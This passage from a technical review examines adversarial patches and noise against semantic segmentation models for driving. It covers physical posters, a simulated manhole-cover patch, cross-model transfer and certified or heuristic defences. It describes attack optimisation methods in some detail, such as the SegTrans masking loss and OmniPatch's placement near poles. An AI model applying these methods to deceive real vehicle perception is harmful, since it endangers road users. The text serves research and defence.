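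The optimised poster changed ICNet's labels over a considerable area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the scene far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect was weaker when the poster was farther from the camera.

Nesti and colleagues conclude that the attacks are "notably less effective in the real world" and question their practical relevance for driving. They call this a promising result, because earlier patches had fooled classifiers and object detectors more easily. In their supplementary material, however, they describe the poster as a possible danger to driving systems and point out that, to save money, they made it smaller than the billboards that could legally stand beside a road. The outdoor test covered too few conditions to show which view is right. It used one model and an EOT patch, not a scene-specific one, and gave no score comparable with those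 from Cityscapes or CARLA. Nesti and colleagues also had practical difficulties, such as finding a quiet street corner that the model segmented well.

Rossolini and colleagues later measured the effect. They covered the poster in each recorded frame with white pixels, ran ICNet again, and counted the pixels outside the poster whose labels changed. The share was below 15% in the early frames, when the car was still some way off, and rose as the car came closer.

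This comparison keeps everything else in the frame the same, but a white rectangle is a weaker control than a random poster, because any colourful print might change a few labels that a blank one would not. The 15% is also not negligible, since it would be about 310,000 pixels in an image of Cityscapes size. The danger depends on which pixels are mislabelled, and a pedestrian can stand right next to a poster. In the simulator, parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output when the car was close to the billboard.

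### A cylinder and a manhole cover

Two other experiments make physical attacks look more feasible, although the attacker had an easier task in both. The printed patch that made a network label a cylinder as a cube comes from Kontár and Horváth's *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They trained a small network on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and it only had to tell these three shapes from the background. The network worked acceptably on photographs of real objects, although it detected some objects in the background that weren't there.

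The patch was trained entirely on generated images, which varied in viewing angle, distance and lighting but kept the objects in the same arrangement. Averaging neighbouring pixels of the patch during training made the results more consistent.

The printed patch still worked on the real cylinder, so a patch can remain effective after being printed and moved from simulation to reality. But Kontár and Horváth show one example, report no success rate, and call for a more thorough study. Their patch was also on the object it relabelled, close to the camera, with little else in view. Both the network and the scene were very different from those in street segmentation.

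Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Manhole*, disguised a patch as a manhole cover. It is meant to make a car detect an obstacle on an empty road, and it also attacks a depth-estimation model. They ran all their tests in the CARLA simulator. To place the cover correctly, they used the distance CARLA records for each pixel to work out which point of the road the pixel shows, then looked up the patch's colour at that point.

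In the main result, an adversarial manhole cover made DDRNet stop labelling 96% of the cover's pixels as "road". Ordinary manhole covers and random patterns changed no labels. The changed labels are errors because a manhole cover is part of the road.

Both the success rate and the loss used to train the cover count only pixels on the cover itself. A second score, which divides the area of all the road pixels that changed by the area of the cover, was 1.02. If the whole cover lay on pixels that the model had labelled as road, the errors outside it amount to only 6% of its area. Suryanto and colleagues also trained a patch with the published code of Nesti and colleagues, and report it as much weaker, with a success rate of 40%. But its second score was 0.95, so by the same calculation the errors outside it amount to 55% of its area. Which patch ranks higher depends on which pixels are counted,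 since Nesti's loss deliberately ignores those under the patch.

The results also varied by model. Covers trained against ICNet caused errors outside the cover over an area roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times its size, while those trained against PSPNet had almost no effect beyond their edges. Nesti's patches had shown the opposite pattern on Cityscapes, damaging PSPNet far more than ICNet. A model's sensitivity to patches evidently depends on what the attacker designs the patch to do.

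When the simulator drew the cover on the road and a car drove towards it, the success rate peaked at 75%, and the segmentation changed only once the car was within 2.2 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in about a quarter of a second, so it has little time to react to the false obstacle. The range may be short because the cover was always between 1.8 and 2.6 metres from the camera during training. A cover trained for longer distances might work from farther away, but it would also take up less of the image.

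### What weakens a patch on the way to the street?

The weak outdoor effect could be due to the viewing angle, the distance, the patch's small share of the frame, the printing, the camera or the design of the model. Nesti's three stages change many of these at once, but the experiments separate the effects of some of them.

A wrong viewing angle or position is enough to defeat a patch. The fixed patches failed in the CARLA simulator, so printing did not cause that failure. Suryanto and colleagues found the same effect of angle and position when they removed parts of their method and tested it under random changes of brightness and contrast. The full method had a success rate of 97%. The rate fell to 27% when they trained the cover at one fixed position, and to 1% when they replaced the accurate projection with random shifts and perspective changes.

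This doesn't explain why patches trained for many views were also weak. With a single billboard in CARLA, the scene-specific attack, which removes the need to guess the viewing angle, lowered mIoU by only about one point more than EOT. The difference should have been much larger if the angle were the main obstacle for the outdoor poster.

The poster's share of the frame is a more likely cause. Nesti's poster would cover $1/d^2$ of the image from CARLA's default camera when facing it from $d$ metres away, which is 4% at 5 metres, 1% at 10 and 0.25% at 20. It would cover as much of the image as the smallest digital patch (2.1%) only within about 7 metres. The action camera may have had a different field of view, which would change these figures, but coverage would still fall with the square of the distance. Nesti and colleagues also found in CARLA that larger patches on the same billboard did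 more damage.

A small patch can work in principle. Kontár and Horváth changed the labels of 7,461 pixels in a Cityscapes image by placing a 2-by-2-pixel patch on a car's headlamp. But they fitted those four pixels to one image and could set their values exactly. A patch that has to work from many viewpoints can't rely on such precision and probably needs more area.

As someone drives past a poster, its distance and the share of the frame it fills change together, so the recorded frames don't show how much each one matters. The simulated billboard had 14 times the area of the poster and would look equally large from 3.75 times as far away. Comparing a poster at 8 metres with a billboard-sized one at 30 metres would therefore show whether distance itself matters, for example through haze or blur. An attacker could also put the patch on something that stays in view. *CARLA-GEAR*, a generator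 of simulated test scenes, includes patches on the back of a truck, which may stay in view of a following car's camera at a steady distance for minutes.

Printing and the camera are the least tested explanations. They can't be responsible for the weak results in CARLA, because those experiments involved no printing or camera noise. Rossolini and colleagues observe that patches disturb a network's internal features less in the real world than on Cityscapes, but the poster also differed in size, distance and surroundings. One could test the effect of printing and the camera on their recorded frames by pasting the original digital patch over the poster, at the same size and angle, instead of covering it with white pixels. Any difference between the outputs for the original and edited frames would come from the printing, the lighting and the camera.

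The model's design explains at least part of why the damage stayed close to the poster. On Cityscapes, too, the patches distorted the output of ICNet and DDRNet mainly in the area around the patch, while they ruined PSPNet's output across the whole image. The outdoor test therefore used a small poster and a model on which the damage had already stayed local in digital tests. Nesti and colleagues did not test PSPNet outdoors, and none of their four models used global attention, which let a corner patch control labels across the image in Yuan's experiments.

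## Do the attacks work on models the attacker has not seen?

Nesti and colleagues trained their poster with full access to ICNet, the model they then attacked. If a car maker keeps its model secret, an attacker has to build the patch or noise on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the car's model.

### Noise that stops once its own model is fooled

Xie and colleagues tested DAG's perturbations on networks that were not used to generate them. The table gives the mIoU (%) on Pascal VOC images. FCN-VGG and the first DeepLab model both have a VGG-16 backbone.

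| Noise built on | FCN-Alex | FCN-VGG | DeepLab, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 48.04 | 65.49 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| FCN-Alex | 3.98 | 64.82 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| FCN-VGG | 46.21 | 4.09 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Both, added together | 4.83 | 4.23 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

Noise from FCN-VGG costs the DeepLab model with the same backbone 26 points and the one with a ResNet-101 backbone only 2.

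Noise transfers better between networks that share a backbone, even when they are trained for different tasks. On another set of images, noise built on an object detector with a VGG-16 backbone lowered FCN-VGG's score from 54.87% to 43.06%. Noise built on FCN-Alex, a segmentation model with a different backbone, lowered it only to 54.08%.

Xie and colleagues call the perturbations for different architectures roughly "orthogonal", because noise built for one barely affects another. Their results from adding the perturbations together support this for FCN-Alex and FCN-VGG, which perform almost as badly under the sum as under their own noise alone.

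The two perturbations lower the score of a third network, ResNet-101, by 0.66 and 2.13 points separately and by 2.85 points when summed. If they were completely orthogonal, summing them would not strengthen the attack on an unseen network. Summing helped more in an object detection test on only 110 images, where four summed perturbations cut an unseen detector's mean average precision from 80.20% to 64.52%, while the best single one cut it to 73.86%.

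DAG is a weak test of transfer, however, because its noise is very small and it stops as soon as the model it attacks mislabels the image. That model may then mislabel many pixels by only a small margin, and a slightly different model can still label them correctly. A minimum-norm attack such as ALMA prox should have the same problem, since it removes any change that isn't needed to make the attacked model mislabel the image.

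An attacker with several models can also optimise a single perturbation on all of them. Poursaeed and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, a universal pattern built jointly on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred better than patterns built on one network. Kang and colleagues (2020) used joint optimisation against two lightweight segmentation models. Fooling those two models is a white-box result, so testing whether the noise transfers requires a third model.

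### The backbone matters more than the head

Attacks seem to transfer much more easily with a larger budget. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) allowed changes of up to 0.03 of the full range, just under 8 levels. Noise built on an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone lowered the mIoU of a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone from 78.6% to 29.8%.

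Gu and colleagues also found that the best number of iterations depends on the backbone. Noise built on a ResNet-based PSPNet began to overfit after about five iterations, so further steps made it transfer less well. Noise built on the VGG-based FCN showed no overfitting even after 10,000 iterations. They attribute the difference to ResNet's skip connections, which carry features past some of the layers, though they did not test a ResNet without these connections.

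A segmentation model has a backbone, which extracts features, and a head, which turns them into labels. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of four heads and three backbones at 8/255 in *SegTrans*. Their results and Gu's show which of the two parts the attacker needs to match. The table gives the mIoU (%) left on Pascal VOC after the attack, with the clean score in brackets. Gu's rows use the ordinary attack, and Song's use SegTrans.

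| Study | Noise built on | Target with same backbone, other head | Target with same head, other backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3: 6.6 (78.2) | ResNet-101: 37.1 (79.1) |
| Gu and colleagues | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | PSPNet: 3.6 (78.6) | ResNet-101: 22.6 (80.6) |
| Song and colleagues | FCN, MobileNet | DeepLabV3+: 0.9 (70.6) | ResNet-50: 20.8 (58.9) |
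| Song and colleagues | DeepLabV3+, MobileNet | FCN: 8.0 (53.0) | ResNet-50: 41.5 (71.3) |

In all four rows, changing the head weakens the attack only a little, but changing the backbone weakens it a lot, even when the new backbone is just a deeper version of the old one. PB-UAP's good transfer was therefore an easy case, since the models involved all had MobileNet backbones.

Song and colleagues' attack lowers the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone by 25 to 74 points, depending on the surrogate. This contradicts their claim that the choice of surrogate has little effect.

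### Making noise less specific to one model

Most methods for improving transfer vary the image during the attack so that the noise can't depend on the details of how one model processes one picture. Gu and colleagues randomly resize the image and its label map in each iteration, because segmentation models process a scene at several scales, and those scales differ between models. With resizing, noise computed on the FCN reduced the ResNet-50 PSPNet's score to 12.2%, compared with 29.8% without resizing.

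SegTrans hides most of the image instead. Its premise is that a segmentation model can use context to repair a disturbed label, for example by recognising a rider from the motorcycle underneath. Models use context differently, so noise that exploits one model's use of it may fail on another. SegTrans therefore divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a small random region in each and blacks out the rest. Every iteration uses five such masks $m_j$ and maximises

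$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathcal L_{CE}\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the surrogate and $\delta$ is the noise. The finished noise covers the whole image.

SegTrans, using an FCN (ResNet-50) as the surrogate, lowered the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-101) on Pascal VOC from 75.6% to 13.0%, while PGD lowered it to 37.7%. Across the 12 comparisons Song and colleagues report, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 22 points more than PGD. *TranSegPGD* (2023), which gives more weight to pixels whose errors seem likely to transfer, improved on PGD by less than 3 points.

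SegTrans's advantage may not come entirely from its masks. MI-FGSM, an older attack designed for classifiers, gained 12 points over PGD in the same tests by following a running average of past gradients. SegTrans also adds larger noise. The signal-to-noise ratios that Song and colleagues report imply a root-mean-square size of about 7.5 levels out of a permitted 8, compared with about 3.3 for PGD and 6.3 for MI-FGSM. Size isn't the whole explanation, because EBAD, an attack that combines several surrogates, gained 13 points over PGD with noise no larger than PGD's. Comparing the attacks at equal root-mean-square size would show how much the masks contribute.

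### An attack without a segmentation model

An attacker might avoid overfitting to a surrogate by not using a segmentation model at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, use an image generator. By Bayes' rule, for an image $x'$ and its label map $y$,

$$\nabla_{x'}\log p(y\,|\,x')=\nabla_{x'}\log p(x'\,|\,y)-\nabla_{x'}\log p(x').$$

The left-hand side is the direction that makes the correct labels more probable, so the attacker changes the image in the opposite direction. A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right if it learns to generate images with and without a label map. Li and colleagues train one network for both tasks by withholding the map in a tenth of the training steps. The attack then takes 30 steps of 2/255, clipping the total change to 8/255. In the 2026 journal version, they describe the attack as pushing images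 towards regions where natural images are rare.

The attacker still needs labelled images to train the diffusion model, and the correct label map for each image they attack. Applying Bayes' rule effectively turns the generator into a segmentation model with an unusual architecture.

On Pascal VOC, the method was only about as effective as PGD noise from a surrogate model. A DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone scored 70.7% on clean images, 61.5% under PGD noise from a PSPNet, and 57.2% under noise from the method's generator. NAA, which attacks the PSPNet's internal features, lowered the score to 36.7%.

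The generator did much better on camouflaged-object detection, where each pixel is either part of a hidden animal or background. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and true maps. For a model with a Swin backbone, the generator lowered this correlation from 0.759 to 0.482. The best attack from a ViT surrogate lowered it to 0.574, and the best from a ResNet-50 surrogate to 0.659.

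Li and colleagues suggest that the method performs poorly with many classes because, unlike an attack on a surrogate's loss, it can't search for the easiest wrong label. With two classes, there is only one wrong label.

They also tried a universal checkerboard pattern that another group had designed to work on any segmentation model without data or queries. It lowered an older VGG-based model's correlation from 0.644 to 0.503, but the Swin model's only from 0.759 to 0.753. Noise evidently doesn't transfer just because it was designed without a particular model in mind.

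### Patches fail even between similar models

*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* gives the clearest negative result. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues trained one patch for each of seven models: three sizes of PIDNet, ICNet, two versions of BiSeNet, and the non-real-time transformer SegFormer. Each patch was 200 by 200 pixels and covered 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, at the centre. They trained the patches on 2,975 images and tested them on the 500 validation images.

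The patches transferred well to new images but had almost no effect on models they were not trained for. Compared with a random patch, a patch trained for the model being tested lowered mIoU by 3.5 to 13 points on five of the models, by 36 points on SegFormer and by 39 on BiSeNetV2. In the 42 tests on other models, the largest drop was 0.23 points.

The SegFormer and BiSeNetV2 patches are convincing evidence that the patches don't transfer, because they severely damaged their own models' predictions but did not harm the other models. A patch that lowers its own model's score by only 4 points would have little effect on other models anyway. Patches did not transfer even between the three sizes of PIDNet. However, the comparison doesn't include two models with an identical backbone, the case in which noise across the whole image transfers best.

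*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trains a single patch on two surrogates, SegFormer and the smallest PIDNet. For the first ten epochs, it attacks only SegFormer, because transformers are easier to fool with patches. For the next ten, it attacks both models and gives more weight to pixels whose predictions the patch has already shifted more than average. In the 2025 study, the patch trained only on SegFormer did not transfer, so a model that is easy to fool isn't necessarily a good surrogate.

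The two surrogates may pull the patch in opposite directions. OmniPatch therefore adds a loss term

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\cos\big(\nabla_p\mathcal L^{\text{SegFormer}},\,\nabla_p\mathcal L^{\text{PIDNet}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the patch. The term is lowest when both gradients point the same way, so it favours changes that harm both models. Without it, the four unseen models kept 2.2 to 3.4 points more mIoU.

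Aggarwal and colleagues also choose where the patch goes. SegFormer is least certain about poles, so they place the patch at uncertain spots on or next to predicted poles. The table gives the mIoU (%) of the unseen models:

| Unseen model | Random patch | 2025 patch for PIDNet-S, at the centre | OmniPatch, at the centre | OmniPatch, near poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 73.9 |
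| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 89.8 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 66.9 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 60.4 |

OmniPatch's headline figures are in the last column, but the fairest comparison with the 2025 patches is at the centre. There, OmniPatch lowers mIoU by about 4 points on all four models, while the 2025 patch has no effect. This is an improvement, but the effect is still far smaller than that of a direct attack. In the 2025 study, the patch made for BiSeNetV2 reduced that model's mIoU to 29.9%.

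Moving the patch to the poles roughly doubles or triples the damage, but some of that may come from hiding the poles, a class with few pixels. The random patch's scores almost match those of the 2025 study on most models, so Aggarwal and colleagues probably placed it at the centre too. Placing a random patch over the same poles would show how much of the drop comes from hiding them.

OmniPatch therefore suggests that training a patch on two dissimilar models gives it a modest effect on others. This is consistent with the 2025 finding, which concerned patches trained on one model. Two of the four unseen models are larger versions of a surrogate, and all four are convolutional. The only transformer in the experiment is SegFormer, which was used to train the patch, so the transfer to unseen transformers claimed in the title remains untested. Neither study printed a patch.

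### The same architecture with different training

Attacks on ordinarily trained models can still work well when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its training images. Li and colleagues trained surrogate and target models on separate halves of Pascal VOC's training set. PGD noise from one PSPNet lowered the score of the PSPNet trained on the other half from 71.6% to 15.9%, a much larger drop than it caused in models with other architectures. Both PSPNets started from backbones trained on ImageNet, which may have given them similar features.

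Adversarial training makes a much larger difference. Croce and colleagues attacked a robust Segmenter, a transformer trained on ADE20K, with noise from two other Segmenters of the same architecture. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training too, but its backbone did not start from a robust classifier. The target labelled 69.1% of pixels correctly on clean images, and the table shows its pixel accuracy (%) under attack:

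| Noise built on | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Segmenter | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| Adversarially trained Segmenter | 66.3 | 63.1 | 57.4 |
| The target itself, using SEA | 55.3 | 33.3 | 8.9 |

SEA keeps the most damaging of three attacks for each image, whereas the transferred noise comes from a single attack. Running that single attack directly on the target at 8/255 lowers its score by 33 points, to 36.2%. Noise from the adversarially trained surrogate lowers it by 6 points and noise from the ordinary surrogate by half a point, although both surrogates share the target's architecture.

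Croce and colleagues take this as further evidence that the target is robust. It is evidence against gradient masking, because noise computed on another model doesn't depend on the target's gradients. But they used neither random resizing nor several surrogates at once, so stronger transfer attacks may exist.

Song and colleagues report that SegTrans still pushes adversarially trained DeepLabV3+ models below 40% mIoU. This seems to differ from the earlier results, but the two need not conflict, because adversarial training varies greatly in strength. DDC-AT, for example, collapsed under better attacks. An attack that transfers to a model with weak adversarial training may have little effect on Croce's models.

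How well noise across the whole image transfers depends most on the backbone and adversarial training, and less on the head and the choice of training images. This ranking comes mainly from convolutional models on Pascal VOC and a single test on a robust transformer. None of these studies varied the head and the backbone separately for patches. To see whether patches follow the same pattern, one could train a patch on one SegFormer and test it on a model with the same backbone but a different head, then on an unrelated transformer.

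## What can a defence guarantee against patches?

Patches rarely work on models they were not built for, but an attacker who obtains a model can build a patch for it. A defence that stops today's patches may fail against a better attack, as DDC-AT did. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible patch up to a given size.

In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) proposed Demasked Smoothing, which they believe is the first certified defence against patch attacks on segmentation models. It works with any existing segmentation model without retraining and can give either of two guarantees. Under certified recovery, a patch cannot change the label of a certified pixel, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is. Under certified detection, a patch may change the label of a certified pixel,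 but the defence then raises an alert at that pixel.

### Five versions of one image

For recovery, the defence divides the image into vertical columns as wide as the largest patch it has to withstand. It then makes five versions of the image, each showing only every fifth column. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on. A patch no wider than a column can touch at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one version, so at least three of the five versions contain no part of the patch.

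Each version lacks about 80% of the image, so an inpainting model first fills in the missing parts from what remains. The segmentation model then labels every pixel in all five completed images, and each pixel gets the label with the most votes. If all five votes agree, the defence certifies the pixel.

The proof takes three steps. Let $K$ be the number of versions and $T$ the largest number that one patch can touch.

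1. Without a patch, all $K$ versions give the pixel the same label $c$.
2. A patch leaves at least $K-T$ versions exactly as they were, because the models never receive the hidden pixels. Those versions still vote for $c$.
3. If $K\ge 2T+1$, then $K-T\ge T+1$, so $c$ still has more votes than all other labels together.

With columns, $T=2$ and $K=5$, so the worst result for a certified pixel is three votes to two. Here are three pixels that truly show road:

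| Pixel | Votes without a patch | Worst case with a patch | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 road | 3 road, 2 pavement | Yes |
| B | 4 road, 1 pavement | 2 road, 3 pavement | No |
| C | 5 pavement | 3 pavement, 2 road | Yes, but wrong |

Pixel C shows that the certificate guarantees a stable label, not necessarily a correct one. The proof doesn't depend on inpainting quality, as long as the models always return the same output for the same input. Poor inpainting makes the versions disagree more often, so the defence certifies fewer pixels, but the certificates it issues are still valid.

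### An alert instead of a stable label

For detection, each version hides only one column. The columns overlap so that every patch lies completely inside at least one of them. If patches are at most 100 pixels wide and the columns are 150 wide, each column can start 51 pixels to the right of the one before. A patch that starts at pixel 51 ends at pixel 150, inside the first column, and one that starts at pixel 52 lies inside the second.

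The defence keeps the model's ordinary output and raises an alert wherever any version disagrees with it. Suppose that before an attack, the ordinary output and all the versions label a pixel as road. One version hides the patch completely, so its label stays road. If the patch changes the ordinary output to pavement, the two disagree and the defence raises an alert.

This argument fails for pixels where the versions disagreed before the attack. Suppose the ordinary output is "pedestrian", but the version that hides the patch gives "road". An attacker who changes the ordinary output and all the other versions to "road" causes no alert. The absence of an alert on an attacked image therefore proves only that the model gives the same label when the patch is hidden, not that the attack left the label unchanged.

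Yatsura and colleagues point out that certified recovery does better here. If all five votes agree on the image the defence receives, the label is the one it would have given without a patch. This is because the attacked image differs from the original only inside the patch, so another patch of the same size could turn it back into the original, and the certificate covers that patch too.

### The price of a proof

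Yatsura and colleagues tested the defence on the validation images of ADE20K (2,000 images, 150 classes) and COCO-Stuff-10K (1,000 images, 171 classes). The patch could cover 1% of the image in the detection tests and 0.5% in the recovery tests. In the table, certified pixels count only if their label is also correct:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary mIoU (%) | Certified pixels, detection (%) | Certified pixels, recovery (%) | mIoU with recovery, no attack (%) |
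|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B, ADE20K | 53.1 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| Swin-B, ADE20K | 48.1 | 61.4 | 46.1 | 22.4 |
| PSPNet, ADE20K | 44.4 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 19.2 |
| PSPNet, COCO-Stuff | 37.8 | 47.1 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| DeepLabV3, COCO-Stuff | 37.8 | 46.6 | 28.7 | 23.1 |

Recovery reduces BEiT-B's mIoU by more than half on unattacked images. Detection leaves the output unchanged but raises false alerts. The paper defines its false alert ratio as a share of the correctly labelled pixels and reports 20.0% for BEiT-B. However, the ratio and the certified share add up to 83.6% with either column or row masks, which suggests that both are shares of all pixels. If so, about 24% of the correct labels trigger a false alert. An alert at a single pixel is then poor evidence of an attack, and a car would have to treat a large part of every ordinary frame as unknown.

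The certified pixels belong mostly to large regions. Yatsura and colleagues computed the share of each class's pixels that were certified and correct. Of the 150 classes, 19, such as building and sky, fill on average more than a fifth of the images they appear in. With recovery on BEiT-B, the share averages 41.3% over these 19 classes and 13.0% over all 150. With detection, the averages are 57.3% and 32.6%. Small objects are hard for any defence to certify, because a patch can cover them completely.

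A deliberately crude baseline shows how much large regions can inflate the certified share. It blackens everything except one narrow column in each version and skips the inpainting. The segmentation model labels the black areas as wall, and so does the vote for most images. The mIoU is only 0.4%, but 28.0% of the pixels count as certified and correct because walls fill so much of ADE20K. For Demasked Smoothing, that share is 47.1% on the same 200 images.

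Inpainting makes a large difference. When Yatsura and colleagues kept their masks but filled the masked areas with black instead of inpainting them, the certified share fell from 62.9% to 21.2% for detection and from 47.1% to 18.6% for recovery. Mask shape also matters. For BEiT-B, recovery certifies 46.2% of the pixels with columns but only 31.7% with rows. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that a vertical strip works better because it usually crosses sky, buildings and ground, while a horizontal one may miss some of them.

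On five V100 GPUs, certifying all of ADE20K took 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 GPU-seconds per image. Inpainting takes roughly as much computation as segmentation, so recovery with five versions takes about as much as ten ordinary segmentations. The versions are independent, so enough parallel hardware could process them all at once, which would shorten the delay without reducing the total computation.

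### One patch of known size

The proof assumes a single patch and an upper limit on its size. A patch slightly wider than a column can touch three columns and so control three of the five votes. With $N$ patches, the defence needs $2NT+1$ versions. Two patches with column masks therefore require nine versions, each showing only a ninth of the image. The single-patch assumption matters because two half-size patches did more damage than one full-size patch to some of the models that Rossolini and colleagues attacked.

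In another respect, the guarantee from column masks is stronger than stated. The proof doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the certificate covers any change within a full-height strip of the image as wide as the patch. For a patch with the same proportions as the image and 0.5% of its area, that strip is 7% of the image's width.

By the earlier estimate for CARLA's default camera, the outdoor poster of Nesti and colleagues would fill more than 0.5% of the frame within 14 metres and more than 1% within 10, so neither certificate would cover it at close range. Yatsura and colleagues also varied the patch size on 200 images. Detection scores stayed high for patches up to 5% of the image, the share the poster would fill at about 4.5 metres. Recovery slowly got worse as patches grew to 2%. Yatsura and colleagues did not test Cityscapes street scenes or any of the real-time models.

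Guarantees for segmentation don't seem to have been extended to larger patches or faster models since then. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) cites only one work on patches when it lists formal defences for this task. More recent work on patch certificates has mainly concerned classifiers:

- Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, certify models that list all the objects in an image, by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question.
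- *CertMask* (2025) lowers the computing cost with a more economical set of masks, and leaves patches of unknown size to future work.
- Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend certified detection to images whose masked versions disagree, a case that Demasked Smoothing leaves uncertified.
- *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify samples that already contain a patch when they reach a deployed model.

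Cheaper masks and certificates despite disagreement would both help segmentation, but a pixel-by-pixel version would still have to label whatever the masks hide.

### Limiting how much attention a patch receives

Defences without a proof can be much cheaper. Global attention lets a patch draw weight from every position in the image, so Yuan and colleagues changed the attention mechanism itself. Their Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM) first squeezes each attention score $A$ into a fixed range:

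$$A'=\frac12\Big(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\Big)\log\Big((N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}\Big).$$

$N$ is the number of positions and $T$ is a threshold, set to 0.3. The new scores lie between zero and the logarithm. The softmax therefore gives any position a weight of at most $T$, which it reaches when that position has the highest possible score and all the others have zero. RAM then sets half of the weights to zero at random, during use as well as in training.

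In the earlier example, ordinary attention gave 78% of the weight to a patch that covered 23 of 1,000 positions. With RAM's squeezing, the patch gets 23% if all other scores are zero. But the proven limit applies to each position separately, and a patch covers many. If the patch's scores were at the top of the range and all others at the bottom, its 23 positions would together get 91% of the weight.

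The main tests repeat the "permute" (swapped classes) and "strip" (stripes) attacks from the earlier comparison of models, with the same patch size. The table gives the mIoU (%) on ADE20K without RAM and then with it. For the attacks, this is again the mIoU with the attacker's target, so a lower score is better for the defender:

| Model | Clean images | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 48.3 / 48.3 | 49 / 34 | 40 / 23 |
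| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.4 / 44.7 | 79 / 52 | 85 / 48 |
| SeMask, Swin | 49.4 / 48.6 | 31 / 18 | 26 / 15 |

RAM barely reduces performance on clean images and makes it harder for the attacker to choose the output. Nearly all of the gain comes from squeezing the scores. On SegFormer, squeezing alone lowers the "permute" score from 49% to 34%, while random dropping alone lowers it only to 47%.

Many labels are still wrong, however. Yuan and colleagues found that under the "permute" attack, RAM raises pixel accuracy outside the patch from 8% to 14% on SegFormer and from 35% to 45% on SeMask, compared with over 82% on clean images. The attacker can also compensate with a larger patch. On SegFormer, a patch 175 pixels wide is slightly more effective against RAM than one 125 pixels wide is without RAM, so doubling the area more than offsets the defence.

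Yuan and colleagues tested RAM against an attacker who knows about it. They added a term to DAG's loss that rewards either a high variance of the attention weights or a high weight on the patch. On the DeiT model with RAM, these attacks reached only 37% and 39% in the "permute" setting, while plain DAG reached 52%. An attacker could set the weight of the extra term to zero and get plain DAG back, so a well-tuned version should never do worse. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks adapted from image classification, reached 60% without any term aimed at RAM. RAM is therefore probably weaker against an informed attacker than the 37% and 39% results suggest.

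### Looking for abnormal activations

Other defences look for signs of a patch inside the network. Patches tend to produce unusually large activations (the values that a layer passes on to the next). Rossolini and colleagues built a detector for real-time models that adds up the activations in one layer and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. They compressed the features and computed the threshold in advance, which made the detector much faster than the method they started from, with similar accuracy. But a single total doesn't show where the patch is, and an attacker may be able to keep the total low.

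Much of the same group addressed both problems with Z-Mask, the defence in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022). Z-Mask first measures how far each activation $h$ lies from its usual value, $z=(h-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation on clean images. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 6 gives $z=8$.

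Z-Mask then averages these values over windows of decreasing size, because isolated large activations also occur in clean images. In a window of 8 by 16 positions, a single value of 8 among zeros averages 0.06, while a patch that fills the window with eights averages 8. Early layers outline suspicious regions precisely but also react to harmless objects, while deeper layers distinguish patches from such objects better but locate them only roughly. Z-Mask multiplies the heatmaps from the early and deeper layers and blacks out the region where both are high if the overall activation there exceeds a threshold.

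Z-Mask is designed for convolutional networks, including ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, and does not change their weights. Rossolini and colleagues report that it detects and masks patches better than earlier methods, both in digital tests and with printed patches. It aims to restore the correct labels only outside the region it blacks out, so whatever the patch covers remains unknown.

They also tested Z-Mask against attackers who knew about the defence, and report that it stayed robust. Z-Mask uses smooth thresholds so that such an attacker can follow gradients through it, which reduces the risk of gradient masking. In a related experiment, they trained patches on a weighted sum of two losses, one that rewards wrong labels and one that penalises large activations. As they gave more weight to keeping activations low, the patches did less damage.

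Rossolini and colleagues conclude that a patch can't avoid the defence without losing its effect. Their conclusion is plausible for the networks they tested, but it is based on the patches their optimiser found, and a better optimiser might find a harmful patch with ordinary activations. Printed patches may also be harder to detect than digital ones, since the group found earlier that patches disturb internal features less in the real world.

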